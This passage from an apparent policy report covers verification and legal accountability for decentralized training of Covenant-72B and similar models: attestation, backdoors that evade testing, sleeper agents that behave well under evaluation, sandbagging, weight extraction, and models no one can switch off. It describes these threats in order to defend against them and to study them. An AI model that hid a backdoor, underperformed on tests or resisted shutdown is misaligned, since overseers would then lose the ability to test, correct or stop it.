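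Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode with a protected Intel processor. Running an evaluation with measurement and attestation took 0.1% to 11% longer than running it on the same protected hardware without attestation. Most of the extra time went into hashing, which took about half a minute for a model with 8 billion weights. This suggests four or five minutes for a model the size of Covenant-72B.

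Chantasantitam and colleagues also attested to the training of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, which made training at most 5.6% slower. To cover data too large for protected memory, their system hashes each record together with its position in the dataset as the program reads it, then multiplies the hashes. The product is the same in any order, so it identifies the dataset even though training reads the records in random order. They ran all of this on one machine. They think several machines could each attest to their share of the data, but they leave proofs of distributed training, including how to handle corrupted machines, to future work.

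Their system also assumes that the model fits on one graphics chip. Covenant-72B takes up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and their chip had 94 gigabytes of memory. Newer hardware may remove this limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also protect the links between chips, and that protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones after changes to the software and settings.

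Confidential computing is typically not yet practical for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Covenant-72B is less than a tenth of that size. The report is the research organization FAR.AI's summary of a workshop it held with the Center for AI Safety in May 2026, where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The workshop treated evidence about training, such as how much computation a developer used, as a direction for future research, and concluded that reliable assurance will probably require a combination of methods.

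A signed result can be genuine and still mislead. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favorable ones. Suppose a model that ought to fail a test has a 10% chance of passing by luck. A developer who tries 20 times will get at least one pass with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

Imamura therefore recommends that whoever relies on the audits specify in advance which audits they require and with what settings. Logging every attempt, including failures, would also help.

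The other weak point is the machine, since whoever has it may be able to steal the TEE's signing key. Imamura cites an attack that did this with less than $1,000 of equipment. Developers therefore shouldn't host their own audits, and Imamura suggests using a cloud company with no stake in the outcome. An open project can follow this advice more easily for tests than for training, because testing needs one trustworthy machine for a few hours instead of one for every contributor. Imamura has shown the method working only on a small scale, with a prototype that ran a security scanner on ordinary Python code and not on a model.

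### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether better tests could ever solve the problem. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it adjust any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. They proved two results:

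| | Tester can only ask questions | Tester can inspect everything |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Any classifier | Two simple kinds that build on random features |
| What the attacker changes | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What testers can't do | Find even one input where the altered model differs from the original | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
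| Assumption | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard |

The assumption about signatures is very safe, because much of the internet's security already depends on it. So any test that only queries a model will miss some backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that such backdoors can survive further training.

The result about testers who can inspect everything is more surprising, because the attacker runs the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and the tester can see the weights, the data and even the random numbers. But it covers only simple models, and nobody has proved or disproved it for a language model like Covenant-72B.

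This attack works through the random numbers, so the remedy is to stop the trainer from choosing them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several parties generate them together. For example, three participants each commit to a digit, then reveal 4, 9 and 8. They add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum, 1. If at least one of them chose at random, and everyone has to reveal, nobody can steer the result. An open project could produce its starting weights and data order this way with almost no extra work.

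An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who control only the labels, meaning which examples come with the bad behavior. The model has to learn the trigger from these examples, so a defender who has as many examples, correctly labeled, can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't plant a trigger that is too complicated for the defender to learn.

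Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers hidden in lists of 16 numbers. The simple trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, and the complicated one on all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret value. With 10,000 trigger examples, the results were:

| Trigger | Backdoored models correct on new lists | Defenders correct on new lists |
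|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models had largely memorized the examples of the complicated trigger, but they had not learned the rule.

This is encouraging, but the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make those hard to find. The proof also doesn't apply to attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which a contributor who can send any update may be able to do. Checking that updates came from the committed data would help with safety as well as honesty, because it would limit attackers to poisoning the data. Even then, the proof would not cover training examples that an attacker had designed around a secret key.

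### How well do backdoor searches work?

Ordinary safety tests are poor at finding backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well during evaluation but harmfully in other contexts, such as when the prompt gave a different year. Schnabl and colleagues mention the related problem that a model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on tests.

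Specialized searches do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that looks for poisoned training data a model has memorized and reconstructs likely triggers from it. On models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers, offers no guarantee, and can't certify a large frontier model. Covenant-72B is about five times the size of the largest model tested.

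Some methods find clues to a backdoor's trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeated a hostile phrase whenever a prompt began with a special marker containing the word "deployment". The paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. With another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An auditor with such a result would know where to look, but couldn't yet show that the model was dangerous.

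It may be easier to detect a backdoor when a prompt triggers it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also reports on simple detectors that read a model's internal signals. In controlled experiments with sleeper agents, they ranked a prompt that was about to cause bad behavior above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, and some did so without information about the trigger. Using these detectors would mean monitoring the model for as long as people use it, so whoever runs the model has to cooperate.

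Filtering the training data beforehand cannot replace these searches. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Changes after the test

An attestation describes one exact set of weights. Every Covenant-72B contributor had a full copy during the run, and Covenant AI then released the weights to everyone. Anyone who has them can train them further and remove whatever made the model pass. At the speed of the original run, one contributor's machine would need about 17 days to process as much text as Covenant AI used for the chat version. A small change using 10 million tokens would take less than 20 minutes.

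Users can check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a TEE hashes the weights once when it starts and includes that hash in every later attestation, so a user can compare it with the hash in the test results. The AViD workshop judged that proving which model version is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

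If the developer changes the model for a good reason, another attestation can connect the old hash to the new one. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this for fine-tuning, and it added at most 2.3% to the time. Someone would then have to repeat the safety tests on the new version.

None of this stops someone who wants the altered model from running it on their own computer, because they have no reason to ask for an attestation.

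### Models that no participant can copy

Pluralis Research plans that no participant will ever have all the weights, which would also prevent anyone from changing the model privately. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, justifies the plan mainly as a way to protect the shares in the model that contributors earn with their work. Anyone with a copy could run the model in a data center more cheaply than the network could, so Long requires that extracting a usable copy take more computing than training the model from scratch.

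Someone could still steal a model that is split into slices by joining the network repeatedly and collecting one slice after another. *Unextractable Protocol Models* counters this by regularly transforming the slices so that old and new ones don't fit together. Suppose one machine multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies the result by 3, so together they multiply by 6. The network then changes the 2 to 10 and the 3 to 0.6. The machines still multiply by 6 together, but a thief who combines the old 2 with the new 0.6 gets 1.2. Transforming the slices every 30 seconds made a model respond 3% more slowly and use 10% more memory. It added 1.6% to training time.

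If this works, a contributor can't quietly fine-tune the model after a safety test, which is an advantage over Covenant-72B. But the transformations seem to offer little protection against someone who controls machines holding every slice of the model at once. Suppose 330 machines are spread at random over seven slices, roughly as in Pluralis-8B. Someone who controls 33 of them would have at least one copy of every slice about 95% of the time, for far less than the cost of training the model. Schnabl and colleagues also note that people may be able to extract a model from its answers alone, even when its weights are well protected.

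The secrecy also makes safety harder to verify. No outsider can hash the complete weights, and the slices change every 30 seconds, so a test result can't be tied to a fixed hash of the model. The operators could publish hashes of the slices and prove that each transformation left the model's behavior unchanged, but this would add thousands of proofs a day. Only a party trusted with a complete copy could run backdoor searches that need the full weights, and the design is supposed to avoid giving anyone such a copy.

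Long argues that decentralized projects would still reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because they would be more transparent, share control among many people and give more people access. The transparency would apply to how the network operates, not to the weights. But Long also acknowledges the lack of an off switch that Kryś and colleagues describe, and calls it the "No-Off Problem". If testers used a new test and found a dangerous ability a year after release, they could warn users, but nobody could withdraw the model.

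## Who answers for a jointly trained model under the law?

When dozens of strangers, rather than one company, train a model that turns out to be dangerous, regulators first have to work out who, if anyone, has legal duties. The EU's AI Act places most duties on a model's "provider", while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place them on a "frontier developer". Applying these terms to open training runs takes some interpretation, and what follows is analysis, not legal advice.

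### The EU: whoever puts the model on the market

Under the AI Act, a provider is any person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market.

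The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover joint projects. If a collaboration or consortium has different people or organizations develop a model for it and then releases the model, the coordinator is usually the provider. The consortium itself might be the provider instead, and officials decide this case by case. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

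A provider normally has to write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU also needs a representative there. Providers of free, open-source models still need the copyright policy and the summary but are exempt from the other requirements. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model for free. A model like the one Pluralis Research plans, with secret weights and paid access, would not qualify.

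The summary of training content could be hard for open projects to write. Gauntlet allows contributors to train on extra data, so a coordinator could describe the data it assigned but might not know what other data contributors used.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Releasing the model as open source doesn't exempt them from any of their duties. Under the guidelines' timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

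### Which computing counts?

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Exceptions are possible in both directions. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, but the provider can contest this.

Splitting the work among many people doesn't keep a model below these thresholds. If a developer creates a model by averaging several sets of weights, or starts from existing weights, the computing used to produce those weights counts too. Developers don't have to count calculations that chips repeat only to save memory, which settles that ambiguity under EU law.

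The treatment of rejected updates is less clear. To test for systemic risk, providers should count all computing that contributed to the model's abilities. If they generate 100 private samples of synthetic text and train on the best ten, all 100 count, which suggests that rejected updates should count as well. But failed experiments with synthetic data don't count if the developer discards the results, which suggests the opposite. Suppose a run's accepted updates took 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and its validators accepted the same share as in Covenant-72B. Counting everything gives

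$$7.5 \times 10^{24} \times \frac{24.4}{16.9} \approx 1.08 \times 10^{25}$$

so the answer would decide whether the law presumes systemic risk.

Providers may estimate how much computing they used, for example with the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Even that accuracy could be hard to reach in an open run. The estimate for the Gauntlet trial ranged from 100 to 200 billion tokens, so the midpoint could have been off by a third.

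A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which may be before training ends. The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before they start, because large runs require them to reserve computing in advance. The coordinator of a permissionless run reserves nothing and can't know how many people will join, so it would have to keep a running total of the compute used and notify the Commission once crossing the threshold became likely.

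### California and New York: whoever starts the training

The two state laws apply only above 10^26 operations, a count that includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing for it.

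"Initiated" describes a coordinator well, but the computing requirement may leave a gap. Suppose 20 contributors each supply 10^25 operations to a joint run, for a total of 2 × 10^26. No contributor used enough computing to be a frontier developer alone. The coordinator started the run, but it could argue that the contributors used the computing. A court might well reject this argument, since the coordinator intended to use their combined computing. SB 53's definitions don't make clear whether the whole group could count as one "person".

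New York's law is clearer on this point. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a person to include joint ventures, associations and any other "group of persons acting in concert". Regulators could therefore argue that the coordinator and contributors are one developer whose computing power should be counted together. It is less clear whether strangers who follow the same software instructions are acting in concert, or which of them would have to file the paperwork.

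Both states reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publishes basic facts about each new model and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
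| Large developers only | Publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Same, and register with the state |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The information on New York's penalties comes from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. An open project in California that used more than 10^26 operations but earned little would have to report incidents, though the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

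New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The original covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model instead. The change matters for open runs because their organizers may not know what contributors spent.

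The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register by then. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration was open by mid-November and that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17.

California's definitions may also change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It has to consider whether people can tell before training starts that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify who is covered, both of which are difficult in open runs.

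### Who answers for Covenant-72B?

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is nearly five times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model but far below every other threshold in these laws. Counting the rejected updates would raise the figure to about 6.9 × 10^23, which crosses no further threshold. The model therefore seems to fall under the EU's basic duties, but not its rules on systemic risk or either state law. Covenant AI presented it in March 2026, so it would not get the extra time to comply that the EU gave providers of models released before August 2025.

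Covenant AI is the most likely provider because it chose the recipe and data, changed the settings during the run and released the weights. Officials could see it as the coordinator of a consortium or as a company that had others develop its model, but would probably treat it as the provider either way. Contributors supplied computing power but did not release the model, and Bittensor distributed rewards, so neither matches the definition of a provider.

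The chat version wouldn't need a separate analysis, because the European Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Someone else who fine-tuned Covenant-72B would normally become a provider only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Reaching that threshold would take about 370 billion tokens, 25 times as many as Covenant AI used for the chat version.

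It is unclear whether the release was part of a commercial activity. Covenant AI is a business and contributors earned tradable tokens, which suggests that it was. An unpaid volunteer project would have a better argument that the Act doesn't apply. It is also unclear whether the model qualifies for the open-source exemptions. Paying contributors in tokens probably doesn't disqualify it, since the Commission's examples of disqualifying payments involve charging users or showing them advertisements, but the guidelines don't discuss token networks. Another open question is how complete a summary of the training content must be when contributors could have added their own data.

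### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

A project might argue that because it is decentralized, nobody is in charge and so nobody can be responsible. The April 2026 dispute between Covenant AI and Bittensor is a useful test of that argument because it was about who actually had which powers.

When Covenant AI left Bittensor, its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", The Block reported. Three people, known as the triumvirate, jointly manage the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor. Dare accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of effectively controlling this group and making changes whenever he liked. According to Dare, Steeves suspended the company's token payments, removed its team's power to moderate its own community channels, unilaterally retired its infrastructure on the network, and timed large token sales to put pressure on the company.

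Steeves first responded that night. He wrote that the episode would lead to the first Bittensor projects that "run headless", and said the network would introduce a form of ownership that depends on how long a team commits its tokens. He did not address the accusations in that response, but the next day he denied that he had suspended the payments or could have.

The two accounts conflict, but some facts don't depend on which is right. A group of three manages Bittensor's upgrades, so identifiable people can change the network's rules. Covenant AI decided on its own to leave and planned to continue training models elsewhere. Some users complained that it had not told its community beforehand, so the people who had supplied the computing apparently had no vote.

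The computers in this run were spread across different places and owners, but a few people still made the decisions that matter legally, such as what to train and when to release it. Whoever controlled the token payments could have ended the run by making it unprofitable, but that power alone wouldn't make them the provider under EU law.

It would be harder to assign legal responsibility for a project with no one in charge. Teutonic, the contest in which each winner trains the previous winner's weights further by any method, is a step in that direction. If every winner added slightly less than a third to the total computing so far, the total would grow about tenfold in eight steps, and the EU's one-third rule might not make any of the winners a provider. The organizers would then be the obvious candidates, if they release the result.

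### Who can verify what?

Lawmakers could also place duties on others involved in a training run, but requiring them to verify something is useful only if they are able to.

| Party | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The recipe, assigned data, accepted updates, approximate compute and test results | How contributors made their updates |
| Validator | Whether an update improves predictions and seems to come from the assigned data | Total compute, or the absence of a backdoor |
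| Large contributor | Its own chips, data and settings, and whether the coordinator averaged the updates correctly | Other contributors' work |
| Cloud company | A customer's chip-hours and volume of traffic | Which training run a job belongs to |
| Storage company | When an account uploaded a file, and whether the file has changed since | How anyone produced the file |
| Site hosting the weights | The file's hash, and how the model does on tests | How anyone trained the model |

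The coordinator is the natural party to bear most duties, including reporting compute, publishing hashes and arranging safety tests. It can also set conditions for contributors to join. Validators know less, and their tests can't rule out a backdoor, so making them liable for every bad update they accept would probably drive away everyone except large companies.

Only large contributors could keep complete records of their own work. A rule could require them to save hashes of their data and optimizer state for a year or two, so that an investigator could replay suspicious rounds. This would be a small burden for someone who owns eight B200 chips but a larger one for a hobbyist with a gaming card.

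A cloud company would have trouble recognizing a joint run from its own records. A contributor who took part in every round of Covenant-72B would have rented eight chips for about 81 days and performed roughly 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of the lower EU threshold. The rental would look like an ordinary job. Traffic patterns may not help much either. Kryś and colleagues note that machines in INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could lengthen this interval to disguise the pattern. Cloud companies could still verify their customers' identities, which would help an investigator who already knew about the run.

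Storage companies and hosting sites can preserve evidence or cut off access. Someone would have to pay them to keep all the updates from a run as large as Covenant-72B. A host can remove a model when a regulator asks, but it can't certify anything about how the developer trained it.

### Could anyone stop a run?

The European Commission can request that a provider reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market. This could work fairly well during a run like Covenant-72B, because the coordinator can stop assigning data and accepting updates. Contributors who already had full copies of the weights could continue from the last checkpoint, but they would need a new coordinator and a new source of rewards. Once the weights are public, a recall removes the official download but not the copies other people hold.

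A peer-to-peer network would have no coordinator to receive the order, and Kryś and colleagues warn that this applies to using a model as well as training it. Long, who works at Pluralis, considers this "No-Off Problem" the most significant long-term risk of decentralized training. The model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. To stop it, nearly everyone would have to withdraw within a short time and give up the income, and newcomers would have to decline to replace them. A model that is persuasive enough might also lead people to add computers.

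Better verification could make this problem worse. Long notes that if a network only spot-checks updates and relies on deposits to deter cheating, a government could stop a dangerous run by joining repeatedly, sending bad updates and forfeiting its deposits. If checks become nearly perfect and take little compute, the network will reject those updates too, and physically disrupting communications may be the only option left. Designers could avoid this by building in an emergency stop that requires, say, several independent organizations to agree, but whoever controls it would have the kind of central power that these networks are supposed to remove.

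Long nevertheless argues that decentralized training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. A few companies now decide how the most capable models behave, and they keep their data and methods secret. If most students learn from AI tutors based on those models, those companies could shape how a generation sees the world. In an open protocol, the data and methods would be public, and people in small countries could own part of a leading model and help govern it. Long also expects companies to race less, because contributors could achieve more by pooling their computers than by competing. Kryś and colleagues see similar benefits in spreading power, and add that countries could train a model together without sending private data across borders.

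The argument about power seems stronger than the one about transparency. Long claims that public data and algorithms would entirely remove the risk of poisoned models, but publishing them doesn't prove that contributors used them, and public data can contain a backdoor that nobody notices. Sharing power also depends on how a network is governed in practice, as the Bittensor dispute illustrates. Long acknowledges that contributors with more computing would still have more influence.

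Long expects participants to agree on standards of responsible use and to block harmful changes to a model. But *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) describes the goal as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the big AI companies, and people who join for that reason may not vote for strict safety rules.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good on balance, but they recommend judging it by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. By that standard, Covenant-72B probably adds little, since it only matches older models whose weights are also public. A peer-to-peer run that produced a model as capable as the best current ones would add much more, because governments can still order the companies that operate those models to switch them off.
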